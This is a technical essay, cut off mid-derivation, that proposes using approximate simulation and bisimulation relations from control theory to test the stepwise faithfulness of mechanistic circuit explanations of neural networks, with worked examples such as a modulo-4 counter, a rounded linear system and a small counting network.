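# Simulation relations as a faithfulness standard for mechanistic explanations of neural networks

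## Circuit explanations, faithfulness and simulation relations

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes down the method that the network ends up using, so researchers in this field try to recover it. An explanation consists of a small program or circuit, with named intermediate states, and a claim that it describes how the network computes something. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the field still needs standard ways of evaluating such claims. Much of the difficulty concerns faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the network really does.

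A simulation relation is an older idea from the theory of programs. It pairs the states of two systems so that paired states look alike and every move of the first system has a matching move in the second that leads to another pair. Control engineers use these relations to design controllers for machines with infinitely many possible states. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) describes the procedure. Engineers build a finite-state model of the machine, design a controller for the model with tools such as graph search, and convert the result into a controller for the machine. The conversion is valid because a simulation relation links the model to the machine.

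An interpretability researcher similarly works with a large continuous system and a small discrete one. No published work appears to apply the control-theoretic relation by name to circuit explanations. Circuits, faithfulness scores and simulation relations each have established definitions, but using simulation relations to measure faithfulness is a proposal that combines them.

### Networks, circuits and patching

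A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes that vector through a sequence of layers. Each layer is a fixed function from one activation vector to the next. If the first vector is x and the layers are f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, the network computes fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x)) …), and the vectors along the way are its intermediate states.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the rest in place. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, use a rule that goes back to work by Nelson Elhage and co-workers in 2021. In compact form it is

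xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + a(xᵢ) + m(xᵢ + a(xᵢ)).

Here xᵢ is the vector that enters layer i. The term a is the sum of the contributions from the layer's attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and m is the contribution of a small feed-forward network, or MLP. Because contributions accumulate, every component can use the output of every component in earlier layers. Researchers therefore represent the network as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one feeds into another. For GPT-2 small, an old language model with 12 layers of 12 heads used in much of this research, the graph has roughly 32,000 edges.

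A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the output. In the most studied example, which concerns indirect objects, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 researchers showed that a small part of GPT-2 accounts for most of this ability. The subgraph is only half of an explanation, which also needs the algorithm that runs on it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls the subgraph the "where" and the algorithm the "what", and connects them with a mapping from activations to values of the algorithm's variables. Its example is a vision network that recognises rectangles, in which some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks that there are four right angles. The mapping must specify which activations count as "right angle present".

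To test a circuit, researchers have to run it, but each component needs a value on all its incoming edges, including those outside the circuit. They supply the missing values by patching, which means overwriting some of the network's activations during a run to see what changes downstream. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes two common choices of replacement value, zero and the activation from a run on a corrupted input. For example, if the prompt says that a war lasted from 1973 to 19–, a sensible continuation is a number above 73. The corrupted prompt replaces 1973 with 1901, which keeps the sentence's structure but removes the requirement that the number be above 73. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses another option, the mean of each activation over a dataset.

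### Scoring a circuit by its outputs

Once a circuit runs, the obvious measurement is to compare its outputs with those of the full network. Shi and colleagues define a task as a dataset of inputs x with reference answers y, together with a score s that rates an output. The faithfulness of a circuit C to a model M is then an expected difference over the dataset, for example

F(M, C) = E[ |s(M(x), y) − s(C(x), y)|ᵏ ], with k = 1 or 2.

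A lower value means a more faithful circuit. Another version in current use is normalised. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* it reads

( E[m(C, x)] − E[m(∅, x)] ) / ( E[m(M, x)] − E[m(∅, x)] ),

where m is the task metric and ∅ stands for the model with every component patched. A perfect circuit scores 1. The two formulas are not interchangeable. Suppose that the model scores 3 on each of two inputs, the fully patched model scores 0 on both, and the circuit scores 5 on one and 1 on the other. The normalised score is 6/6 = 1, which looks perfect, while the average absolute difference is 2. In a ratio of averages, errors in opposite directions cancel.

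The patching method also matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that seemingly minor patching details change faithfulness scores, and that no single combination of patching method and metric recovers the whole known circuit on the indirect-object task. Published circuits also do not perform especially well on strict tests. Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. The two that researchers had built into a model by hand passed every test. None of the four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers passed the equivalence test, which requires the circuit and the model to be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. These four were still far from random subgraphs.

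### What matching outputs leave open

Better measurement could reduce these problems, but an explanation with a perfect output-based score can still be wrong about how a network works. For example, suppose two programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. One loops and keeps a running total (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), while the other computes n × (n + 1) / 2. Because they agree on every input, each would get a perfect score as an explanation of the other, despite giving a false account of how the other works.

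Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, name the two standards separately. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the explanation's intermediate states to closely match the model's activations at each layer, for inputs from a stated distribution. A plainer name for this is stepwise faithfulness.

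The distinction matters in practice because researchers test explanations on some inputs and want to rely on them for others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the extreme case of a single input, where the circuit may compute a vastly different function that happens to match the model on that input. Adding edges can then bring the circuit closer to the model overall while worsening the match on that input. Testing on more inputs reduces this problem, but it cannot distinguish the loop from the formula, because they agree on every input.

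Trained networks that behave the same way can differ internally. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Earlier work had found networks that represent numbers as angles and add the angles. Networks with a similar structure tended to learn a qualitatively different algorithm, and small changes in width or attention strength could change which algorithm they learned. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far is odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the running answer, by replacing those units' activations with ones from another input and checking whether the output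 changed accordingly. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. Networks that need different numbers of units may still use the same algorithm, but the differences show that accuracy doesn't determine how a network is arranged internally.

The same researchers constructed a cleaner case in which a noisy network with feedback and a simple feed-forward chain have exactly the same output probabilities when the experimenter reads them. No number of these input-output trials can distinguish the two, but recording from one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

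The ambiguity also arises inside a single network. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for subgraphs that solve the indirect-object task with everything else set to zero, and penalised overlap with subgraphs they had already found. Two of the resulting subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both have 100% accuracy, yet they share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union. Accuracy here only requires ranking the right name above the wrong one, so a finer metric might distinguish them. But both are good circuits by the measures in common use, and their scores give no reason to call either one *the* mechanism.

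*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, re-examined the two kinds of modular-addition network and found that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders. The networks differ in their details but do the same thing at a higher level. A standard of stepwise faithfulness therefore has to allow an explanation to leave out detail, but still be strict about the detail it keeps.

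### Simulation and bisimulation

Computer scientists met a version of this problem around 1970. *where simulation came from* (2025), a blog post, reproduces a handwritten memo from that year by Robin Milner. Milner observed that programmers often think in terms of natural objects, such as strings or sets, but write code that stores them in a less natural form for speed. In one of Milner's examples, a program replaces every occurrence of a character in an array with the contents of another array, so that replacing each "o" in "foo" with "bar" gives "fbarbar". The code manipulates array positions, but the programmer is thinking of an ideal, unwritten program that operates on strings. Milner proposed relating the states of the two programs explicitly, so that a proof that the ideal program is correct carries over to the real one. Milner published the definition in *An Algebraic Definition of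 Simulation Between Programs* (1971), which describes classes of mutually simulating programs as approximations to the algorithms they express.

Later authors state the definition for transition systems. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) defines a transition system as a set Q of states, a set L of inputs or actions, a set δ of moves (triples of a state, an input and a next state), a set O of observations, and an output function H that assigns an observation to each state. Many authors also mark some states as initial. A system is deterministic if it has one initial state and at most one move for each state and input.

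Let T₁ and T₂ be transition systems with the same inputs and observations, and let R be a set of pairs (q₁, q₂), with q₁ a state of T₁ and q₂ a state of T₂. Call the members of a pair partners. R is a simulation relation from T₁ to T₂ if it meets three conditions:

1. Every initial state of T₁ has a partner among the initial states of T₂.
2. Partners show the same observation: H₁(q₁) = H₂(q₂).
3. Whenever q₁ and q₂ are partners and T₁ can move from q₁ to q₁′ on input u, T₂ can move from q₂, on the same input u, to some partner q₂′ of q₁′.

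R is a bisimulation if it also meets the same conditions with T₁ and T₂ exchanged, so that each system can match every move of the other. This two-way version goes back to David Park's 1981 paper *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, which applied it to finite automata, where the relevant observation is whether a state is accepting. Where Park writes that one automaton "simulates" another, many later authors would say that the second simulates the first. The phrase "from T₁ to T₂" avoids this ambiguity.

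The relation guarantees that every observed run of T₁ is also an observed run of T₂. By condition 1, the initial state of any run of T₁ has a partner in T₂. By condition 3, T₂ can follow each move of that run to a partner of the next state. By condition 2, the two runs show the same observations throughout. A safety property, which states that some bad observation never occurs, therefore holds of T₁ if it has been proved of T₂. Claims that something *can* happen do not transfer, because T₂ may have runs with no counterpart in T₁. *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2015) records the corresponding result for bisimulation, that the two sets of observed runs are equal.

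The proof method is local. To establish a relation, one checks single moves from single pairs and never has to examine a whole run. Davide Sangiorgi, a former student of Milner's who wrote a history of the subject, regards this as the technique's strength.

Simulation can require more than inclusion of runs. For example, one vending machine might take a coin and then let the customer pick tea or coffee, while another selects which of the two to offer when the coin drops. Both allow the sequences coin–tea and coin–coffee, but no simulation relation exists from the first machine to the second, because after the coin the first can still serve either drink and no state of the second can match both moves. Park gives a similar abstract example. Park also proved, however, that if T₂ is deterministic, a simulation relation from T₁ to T₂ exists exactly when T₂ accepts every sequence that T₁ accepts.

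### A counter modulo 4

A small counter illustrates the conditions. It has the states 0, 1, 2 and 3, starts at 0 and receives one bit at a time. Its display shows only whether the count is odd.

| State | Display | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | odd | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | even | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | odd | 3 | 0 |

The counter can be compared with a machine that has just two states, Even and Odd. This smaller machine starts in Even, stays put on input 0 and switches on input 1. We pair the counter's states 0 and 2 with Even, and 1 and 3 with Odd. The initial states are partners, and partners display the same thing. On input 0 neither machine changes state, and on input 1 both change parity, so partners always move to partners. Checking this for four pairs and two inputs takes eight checks, which cover bit strings of every length. Since each machine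 has exactly one move per input, the same checks work in the other direction, so the pairing is a bisimulation. Anything proved about the small machine's display, such as that two consecutive ones always restore it, also holds for the counter. The small machine's state does not determine whether the count is 0 or 2, because both are paired with Even.

The outputs and the moves each rule out grouping the states as {0, 1} and {2, 3}. State 0 shows "even" and state 1 shows "odd", so no single state can be the partner of both. Input 1 sends 0 to 1, in the same group, but sends 1 to 2, in the other group. A deterministic two-state machine has only one move on input 1 from the state that stands for {0, 1}, and that move cannot match both.

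Changing the display fixes part of this. Suppose the counter shows "low" for 0 and 1 and "high" for 2 and 3, and the two-state machine can either stay or switch whenever it receives a 1. The small machine can then match every move of the counter, so there is a simulation relation from the counter to the small machine. There is no bisimulation, because the small machine can stay low forever while receiving only ones, and the counter cannot. Starting from 0, two ones always bring the counter to "high", but this can't be proved from the small machine alone. Reasoning from a one-way relation is sound, but the relation can be too loose to prove the fact we need.

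### From counters to networks

The definition carries over to a network fairly directly. Let T₁ be the network, divided into steps such as layers or the processing of single tokens. Its states are the activation vectors between steps, and its moves are the steps. Its initial states come from the domain, the set of inputs on which the explanation is supposed to hold. Let T₂ be the explanation. A relation between T₁ and T₂ specifies which activation vectors stand for which intermediate state of the program. Barez and colleagues point to a loose precedent in 1990s studies that described recurrent networks as finite-state automata.

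The "consistent mapping" of Méloux and colleagues comes close to such a relation. It requires that running part of the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then running the algorithm. If the outputs agree too, the mapping is a simulation relation in which each activation vector has a single partner. (Causal abstraction, a neighbouring standard, asks for a similar agreement after interventions.)

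Park's result on deterministic systems matters here because a network's forward pass is deterministic, as are most programs that researchers would offer as explanations. If the final output is the only observation, a simulation relation exists whenever the outputs agree, because we can pair the network's state after i steps on input x with the program's state after i steps on the same x. Even the loop and the formula would be related in this way, once the shorter program is padded with idle steps. The mere existence of a relation therefore adds nothing to behavioural faithfulness. A relation adds something only if the researcher commits to a particular pairing beforehand or treats intermediate states as observations.

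Even a definite pairing may fit several explanations, so a relation of this kind is better suited to rejecting a wrong explanation than to identifying a right one. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subgraphs that reproduce the outputs perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate readings each. Exclusive-or has only four input combinations, so there are few chances to rule out a wrong reading. In further experiments, the number of readings fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, up to four. The number grew steeply with network size, from a median of 38 at two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 at five.

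Exactness is a further obstacle, because activations are real numbers and a short program will rarely track them exactly. Control theorists faced the same problem with physical systems. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008) describes equality of outputs as a "quite strong" requirement when observations can be close without being equal, and relaxes it to agreement within a stated precision, ε. Could a simulation relation with a stated error grade an explanation of a neural network in the same way, and would the grade add information beyond agreement between outputs?

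## Approximate simulation in control theory

Control engineers allow for error in a simulation relation by relaxing one of its conditions. The exact relation requires related states to have the same observation, but Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, require only that the observations be close.

### Simulation with a stated precision

The definition needs a way to measure how far apart two observations are. Let d be a distance on the set of observations, such as the difference between two temperatures, and let ε be zero or a positive number. A relation R from T₁ to T₂ is an approximate simulation relation of precision ε if every pair (q₁, q₂) in R satisfies

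d(H₁(q₁), H₂(q₂)) ≤ ε

and the conditions on initial states and moves hold as before. Setting ε = 0 gives back the exact relation, and the two-way version is an approximate bisimulation.

The tolerance ε applies to observations but not to moves. Related states may have slightly different observations, but their next states must also be related, so the observations stay within ε of each other however long the systems run. This bounds the accumulated error. Checking that each step is nearly right when it starts from matched states bounds only the error of a single step, which can be much smaller than the accumulated error.

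A safety bound proved for a model also holds for the system it approximates, once the bound is loosened by the precision of the simulation relation. If a model of a boiler never exceeds 90 degrees, and an approximate simulation relation of precision 2 runs from the boiler to the model, the boiler never exceeds 92 degrees. When an engineer simplifies a system in several stages, the precisions add. If T₂ matches T₁ within ε₁ and T₃ matches T₂ within ε₂, then T₃ matches T₁ within ε₁ + ε₂.

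Girard and Pappas use the smallest achievable precision as a distance between systems. This distance depends on direction. The distance from the counter with the display "low" or "high" to its two-state model is zero, but the distance from the model to the counter is the gap between "low" and "high".

The smallest precision of an approximate simulation between two deterministic systems equals the largest gap between their observed runs on the same inputs. This is the approximate version of Park's result, so stating an error is not enough to turn behavioural faithfulness into stepwise faithfulness.

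### Simulation functions

For systems with finitely many states, a computer can find the relation by starting with all pairs of states whose observations differ by at most ε. It then deletes every pair in which the first state has a move that the second cannot match, where a match must lead to a remaining pair. It repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining pairs form the largest approximate simulation relation with precision ε. With infinitely many states, the procedure may never finish.

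Engineers then look for a simulation function V, which assigns a number to each pair of states and has two properties:

- It is at least as large as the difference in observations: V(q₁, q₂) ≥ d(H₁(q₁), H₂(q₂)).
- It does not grow along matched moves: for every move of T₁ from q₁ to q₁′, T₂ has a move on the same input from q₂ to some q₂′ with V(q₁′, q₂′) ≤ V(q₁, q₂).

The pairs with V ≤ ε form an approximate simulation relation of precision ε. The first property keeps their observations close, and the second keeps their next states in the relation. A single function therefore gives a relation for every ε. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximate bisimulation relations for constrained linear systems*, use the two-way version, called a bisimulation function, in the same way.

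Simulation functions are based on Lyapunov functions, which are quantities, often similar to energy, that never increase as a system runs. Engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a machine settles down. A simulation function applies the same method to put an upper limit on the mismatch between two systems, but a badly chosen function can give a limit far above the true mismatch.

### Rounding a one-dimensional system

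A system with a single number as its state shows how errors accumulate. At each step it multiplies its state by a positive constant a and adds an input:

xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ + uₖ.

The model does the same calculation but rounds the result to the nearest multiple of 0.1. On any bounded range it has finitely many states. Rounding changes a number by at most 0.05, which is the local error. Let eₖ be the gap between the system and the model after k steps. Both receive the same input, so the input cancels, and

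eₖ₊₁ ≤ a·eₖ + 0.05.

If they start at the same grid point, the gap after n steps is at most 0.05·(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹). If a is below 1, this sum is less than 0.05/(1 − a) for every n.

| a | Bound after 1 step | After 4 steps | After 12 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.094 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.172 | 0.359 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.600 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.268 | 1.98 | none |

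All four systems have the same local error, but after 12 steps the bound for a = 1.2 is about twenty times the bound for a = 0.5. The gap can get arbitrarily close to each bound, because an input sequence can keep the rounding error at almost 0.05 in the same direction at every step.

A finer grid helps much less when a is above 1. With a spacing of 0.01, the bound for a = 1.2 reaches 1.96 after 24 steps, so using ten times as many cells adds only 12 steps before the bound is about as large as it was with the coarser grid. The bound is still finite for a system that always stops after a fixed number of steps. For a = 1.2 and 12 steps, it is about 40 times the local error.

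For a below 1, there is a simulation function. The plain gap |x − q| does not qualify, because a system and model that agree exactly can be 0.05 apart one step later. The function

V(x, q) = max( |x − q|, 0.05/(1 − a) )

does qualify. A gap above 0.05/(1 − a) shrinks at the next step, and a smaller gap cannot grow past that value.

### Incremental stability and grids

The condition that a is below 1 has a counterpart for systems with many dimensions and curved dynamics. A system is incrementally stable if any two trajectories under the same input converge, wherever they start. Formally, if the trajectories are x(t) and y(t), then

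‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − y(0)‖, t),

where β increases with the initial gap and falls to zero as time passes. In the one-dimensional example, β(r, k) = aᵏ·r. Ordinary stability only concerns the return to a resting state, while incremental stability compares every trajectory with every other. It permits the gap to widen at first, as long as it eventually closes.

Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, proved that a grid can stand in for any incrementally stable system. They observe the system at intervals of τ and lay a grid of spacing η over its states. They also replace its inputs with a list that is dense enough to reach within μ of any point that the original inputs can reach in one interval. If

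β(ε, τ) + μ + η/2 ≤ ε,

the sampled system and the grid model are approximately bisimilar with precision ε. Matching moves may use different inputs here, which is a slight relaxation of the earlier definition.

The proof pairs a real state x with a grid point q whenever they are at most ε apart, then bounds the gap after one step. If the real system moves from x to y, the same input applied at q would lead to a point within β(ε, τ) of y. Switching to an input from the list moves that point by at most μ, and rounding to the grid moves it by at most η/2. The new gap is at most the sum of these three bounds, which the condition keeps at or below ε, so the new states are also paired. In the other direction, the real system can use the model's input. For the one-dimensional example, the condition becomes a·ε + 0.05 ≤ ε, which gives the same limit of 0.05/(1 − a).

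Because β(ε, τ) falls below ε once τ is long enough, an engineer can choose any precision and then find a grid that achieves it. If the range of states is bounded, the model is finite.

Pola and colleagues demonstrated this on a motor-driven pendulum with friction. They required a precision of 0.25 in angle and angular velocity, each between −1 and 1. With two seconds between samples and a grid spacing of 0.4, the terms for the initial gap, the inputs and the rounding are about 0.024, 0.024 and 0.2, which add up to just under 0.25. The model has only 25 states, although its list of torques has about 20,000 entries. A simple search of the model found torques that switch the pendulum between a short and a long swing. In a simulation of the full equations with these torques, the pendulum stayed within 0.25 of the plan at all 12 sampling times, though the theorem gives no guarantee between samples.

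Stability is close to necessary for a result of this kind. Pola and colleagues consider the system dx/dt = x, which has no input and moves away from zero exponentially. A model with countably many states cannot match each real number to a different state, so two different starting points must share a model state. The two-way relation then requires their trajectories to keep sharing model states as they move apart. For any ε, the trajectories are eventually more than 2ε apart, and no model state can then be within ε of both.

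A one-way relation is still possible for unstable systems, because a model can allow several next cells to cover trajectories that spread apart. Such a model has runs that the real system cannot follow, so the real system might have a controller even if an engineer finds none for the model. Pola and colleagues point out that with an approximate bisimulation, a controller exists for the real system exactly when one exists for the model, up to the stated precision.

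Engineers can also avoid repeated rounding by moving the cells along with the system, so that states that start in one cell stay together. Long, Su and colleagues (2026) do this in *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining*. Their model of a humanoid robot's arm corresponds to a = 1 in every dimension. Since reaching for an object takes a limited number of steps, they obtain a finite model that is exactly bisimilar to the arm's equations over that period. For longer periods, they need stability to truncate the model.

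The same researchers compared guaranteed errors with measured ones on a stable three-dimensional system. When they made the system's natural directions of motion more nearly parallel, the guaranteed error rose from 1.7 to 29, while the measured error rose only from 0.48 to 0.59. A large guaranteed error can therefore result more from a weak proof technique than from a bad model.

### The number of cells

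The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 cells per axis, a grid has 100 cells in one dimension, 10,000 in two and a million in three. The three-dimensional tests by Long and colleagues used from 243 to 3.6 million cells. Pola and colleagues list this growth, which affects inputs as well as states, among the main obstacles to using their method.

For neural networks, a grid over the activations would have far too many cells to be practical. An activation vector in GPT-2 small has 768 entries. Even two cells per axis, which would record only whether each entry is above or below some threshold, would give 2⁷⁶⁸ cells, or about 10²³¹, for a single position in the text. Such a coarse grid would also preserve little information about the values.

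A relation can also be defined without a grid, by a formula that pairs infinitely many states at once, such as "at most ε apart". In *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024) train one neural network to represent the relation between two continuous systems and another to choose the matching inputs. They also give conditions under which the trained networks guarantee that the two systems stay close, provided that small changes to either system have proportionally limited effects. For a circuit explanation, the program's named states could likewise replace the grid cells, and there may be only a few of them.

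### Relations that carry a controller back

Engineers usually build a finite model to design a controller for the real machine. The controller sets some of what affects the machine, but not disturbances such as wind, friction and measurement noise. An ordinary simulation relation doesn't distinguish between the controller's choices and these disturbances.

Suppose that in a model of a delivery robot, the command "forward" always leads from cell A to cell B. On a wet floor, the real robot may reach B or slide into C. A simulation relation from the model to the robot allows this because one of the robot's possible moves reaches B, but a plan that depends on reaching B can still fail. Plain approximate bisimulation has the same weakness. According to *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007), controllers designed with it do not transfer robustly to systems with disturbances.

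Alternating simulation fixes this by letting the engineer choose the real system's input but requiring the model to match every outcome that could result. Let x₁ be a state of the real system and x₂ its partner in the model. For every input u₂ that the model allows at x₂, the real system must have an input u₁ such that, whatever next state x₁′ results, the model could have moved under u₂ to a partner of x₁′. The robot fails this test because the model has no outcome of "forward" that corresponds to sliding into C. Adding C to the model's possible outcomes restores the relation, and the planner must then account for C.

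Alternating simulation guarantees that any controller for the model has a counterpart for the real system, but running that counterpart can take a lot of computation. A feedback refinement relation is a stricter version that keeps this computation small. It requires that the real system accept the model's input unchanged, and that the model's possible next cells include every cell containing a possible next state of the real system. The resulting controller measures the state, looks up its cell and applies the input that the model's controller prescribes there.

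*Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) states the condition with a map H from real states to cells. If F₁(x, u) is the set of real states that can follow x on input u, and F₂ does the same for cells, then

H(F₁(x, u)) ⊆ F₂(H(x), u).

Taking a step and then translating the resulting state must give a state that the model can reach in one step from the translated starting state. Méloux and colleagues use a similar condition for circuits, called consistent mapping, but they require the two results to be equal.

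*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) also proves a converse. If every controller for the model works on the real system through the lookup alone, the lookup must be a feedback refinement relation. Calbert and colleagues extended this two-way result to four other relations, two of which they introduced. They place an interface between the model's controller and the real system to turn the model's inputs into real ones. Each relation holds exactly when an interface of a particular design works for every possible controller for the model.

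| Relation | How the interface works | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating simulation | Stores the current cell and input, then consults the model after each move to choose the next cell | The whole model must be available while the machine runs |
| Predictive simulation | Uses the exact state to choose the next cell before acting | A more complex interface |
| Feedforward abstraction | Follows cells planned in advance and corrects deviations | Feedback must usually be able to make nearby trajectories converge |
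| Memoryless concretization | Looks up the current cell, then adjusts the input to the exact state | The model must allow more next cells |
| Feedback refinement | Looks up the current cell and applies the model's input unchanged | The same, with no adjustment inside a cell |

The designs follow from the order of "for every" and "there exists" in the definitions. In alternating simulation, for example, the partner of the next state comes last, after the outcome is known, so the interface has to wait for the outcome before it looks for a suitable cell.

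Calbert and colleagues compare alternating simulation with memoryless concretization on a system that has to cross five cells, two of which overlap. Under alternating simulation, the best plan needs three moves in the worst case. Under memoryless concretization it needs four, because a state in the overlap belongs to two cells and the plan has to allow for both. In a two-dimensional example, one move has four possible next cells under alternating simulation and 15 under memoryless concretization. This extra uncertainty can leave the planner with no solution. Long and colleagues make a related criticism of feedback refinement, arguing that assigning states to cells afresh at every step makes the model's moves uncertain and the resulting controllers overcautious.

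Choosing a different input for the real system can compensate for instability. In the one-dimensional example with a = 1.2, suppose the model receives the input u and the real system receives u − 0.7·(x − q). This correction reduces the factor on the gap from 1.2 to 0.5, and the error stays below 0.1. Feedback refinement rules this out because it requires the same input throughout a cell. The correction also requires a motor strong enough to deliver it.

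### Tolerating a larger mismatch

Limits on the real system's inputs motivated a further relaxation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations*, consider an object moving along a line. The real controller sets the object's acceleration, up to a maximum, while a simpler model lets the controller set the velocity directly. If the model's velocity jumps, the real object needs time to catch up. Approximate alternating simulation requires a match for every input to the model, including abrupt ones, so it holds only with a large ε.

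Their relation also takes the model's current input into account. In the example, it compares the real position with the model's position and the real velocity with the velocity the model's controller has just commanded. The relation no longer requires a match for every input to the model. For linear systems, Huang and colleagues give a simulation function that works as long as the model's input changes slowly enough and any jumps are small. The mismatch stays below 2r/c, which has the same form as 0.05/(1 − a). Here r limits how fast new mismatch arises, and c measures how fast old mismatch fades.

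In one test, the commanded velocity rose steadily from 0 to 1 and then stayed there. The new relation held with a precision of 0.5, while no ordinary relation existed at that precision. An earlier control method based on the ordinary relation let the positions drift further apart. Every pair of systems that satisfies the ordinary relation also satisfies the new one, but some pairs satisfy only the new one because its guarantee is weaker. That guarantee may not cover a controller that changes its commands abruptly.

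### Choosing a relation for its use

Engineers thus choose a relation based on what they want to do with the model. A one-way relation from the machine to the model is enough to prove that the machine never overheats, but they need a two-way relation to conclude that no controller exists when a search fails to find one. If the controller faces disturbances, they need an alternating relation. If it must run on a cheap processor, they may choose feedback refinement, even though it makes planning harder.

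Researchers use a circuit explanation to predict a network's intermediate states and outputs on a stated domain, not to design a controller and transfer it back to the original system. Once the input is fixed, the forward pass is deterministic, so the distinction between choices and outcomes disappears, and the natural starting point is plain approximate simulation from the network to the explanation. However, an ordinary forward pass has no equivalent of the interface that pulled the unstable system back towards its model. If an explanation is slightly wrong at one layer, the later layers determine whether that error shrinks or grows.

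## Turning the definition into a test for a circuit

To apply an approximate simulation relation to a circuit, a researcher must decide which points in the network's run to compare with the explanation, how to translate between the two, and how much mismatch to allow. No published standard for circuit explanations appears to combine these choices in the same way, although several are similar.

A small network can serve as an example. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are bits, and its input x₃ is a number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with the task. The network computes

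s = x₁ + x₂ + 0.1·x₃

y = relu(s) − 2·relu(s − 1),

where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The proposed explanation is a program with two steps. It counts the ones among x₁ and x₂, then outputs 1 if the count is 1 and 0 otherwise.

### What the researcher has to fix

The researcher first divides both systems into steps, such as layers or the processing of single tokens. The counting network has one step from the inputs to s and another from s to y.

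The abstraction map α then translates the activations between steps into states of the explanation. In the example, α drops x₃ from the input and reads s as the count and y as the output. Since s can be fractional, such as 1.07, the program rounds the count to the nearest whole number before checking whether it is 1. In a larger network, α is often a trained decoder. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) trains a network to sort, using the intermediate states of insertion sort as supervision. It applies the network's output decoder after every processing step and compares the results with the true insertion-sort states on 64 sequences.

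The test also needs a distance d between states of the explanation. For counts, d can be the absolute difference. For symbols such as "noun" and "verb", d can be 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Any tolerance below 1 then requires exact agreement, and the average distance is the share of cases in which the symbols disagree.

Finally, the researcher states the domain and what counts as an observation. For the counting network, the domain contains all four pairs of bits and every x₃ from 0 to 1, and the observations are the count and the output. If the output were the only observation, the test would measure only behavioural faithfulness.

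### The commuting square

The test relaxes consistent mapping, which requires stepping and then translating to give exactly the same result as translating and then stepping. For step i from an activation x, the two results only have to be close:

d( α(fᵢ(x)), gᵢ(α(x)) ) ≤ δ,

where fᵢ is the network's step, gᵢ is the explanation's step and δ is a tolerance. The left-hand side is the local error. The condition must hold for every x that the network can reach from an input in the domain.

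In a diagram, the network's step runs along the top of a square, the explanation's step along the bottom, and α down both sides. The square commutes if both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right corner always give the same result. For deterministic systems, a bisimulation that gives each state of the larger system a single partner is a set of commuting squares with matching observations. Such squares also appear in causal abstraction, where the horizontal arrows stand for interventions.

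The idea applies to any computation that repeats a step function f on a set of memory states until it halts. An abstraction is a map α to a smaller set of states, together with an abstract step that makes the square commute. If α reaches every abstract state and the square commutes exactly, the abstract step must send α(x) to α(f(x)), so choosing α determines the rest of the explanation. If the square only has to commute within a tolerance, there is still some freedom in choosing the abstract step.

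Without restrictions on α, even a very poor explanation can pass, because some useless maps also make the square commute. One such map sends every memory state to the same abstract state. Another does the rest of the computation itself, so the abstract state is already the final output and the abstract step changes nothing. The researcher therefore has to name the intermediate states in advance and restrict α. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes one restriction, called constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm depends on a separate group of neurons.

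The accumulated error depends on the local errors and on the explanation's own steps. Let xᵢ be the network's activation after i steps, and let qᵢ be the state of the explanation after it has run by itself for i steps on the same input. The accumulated error is eᵢ = d(α(xᵢ), qᵢ), and by the triangle inequality

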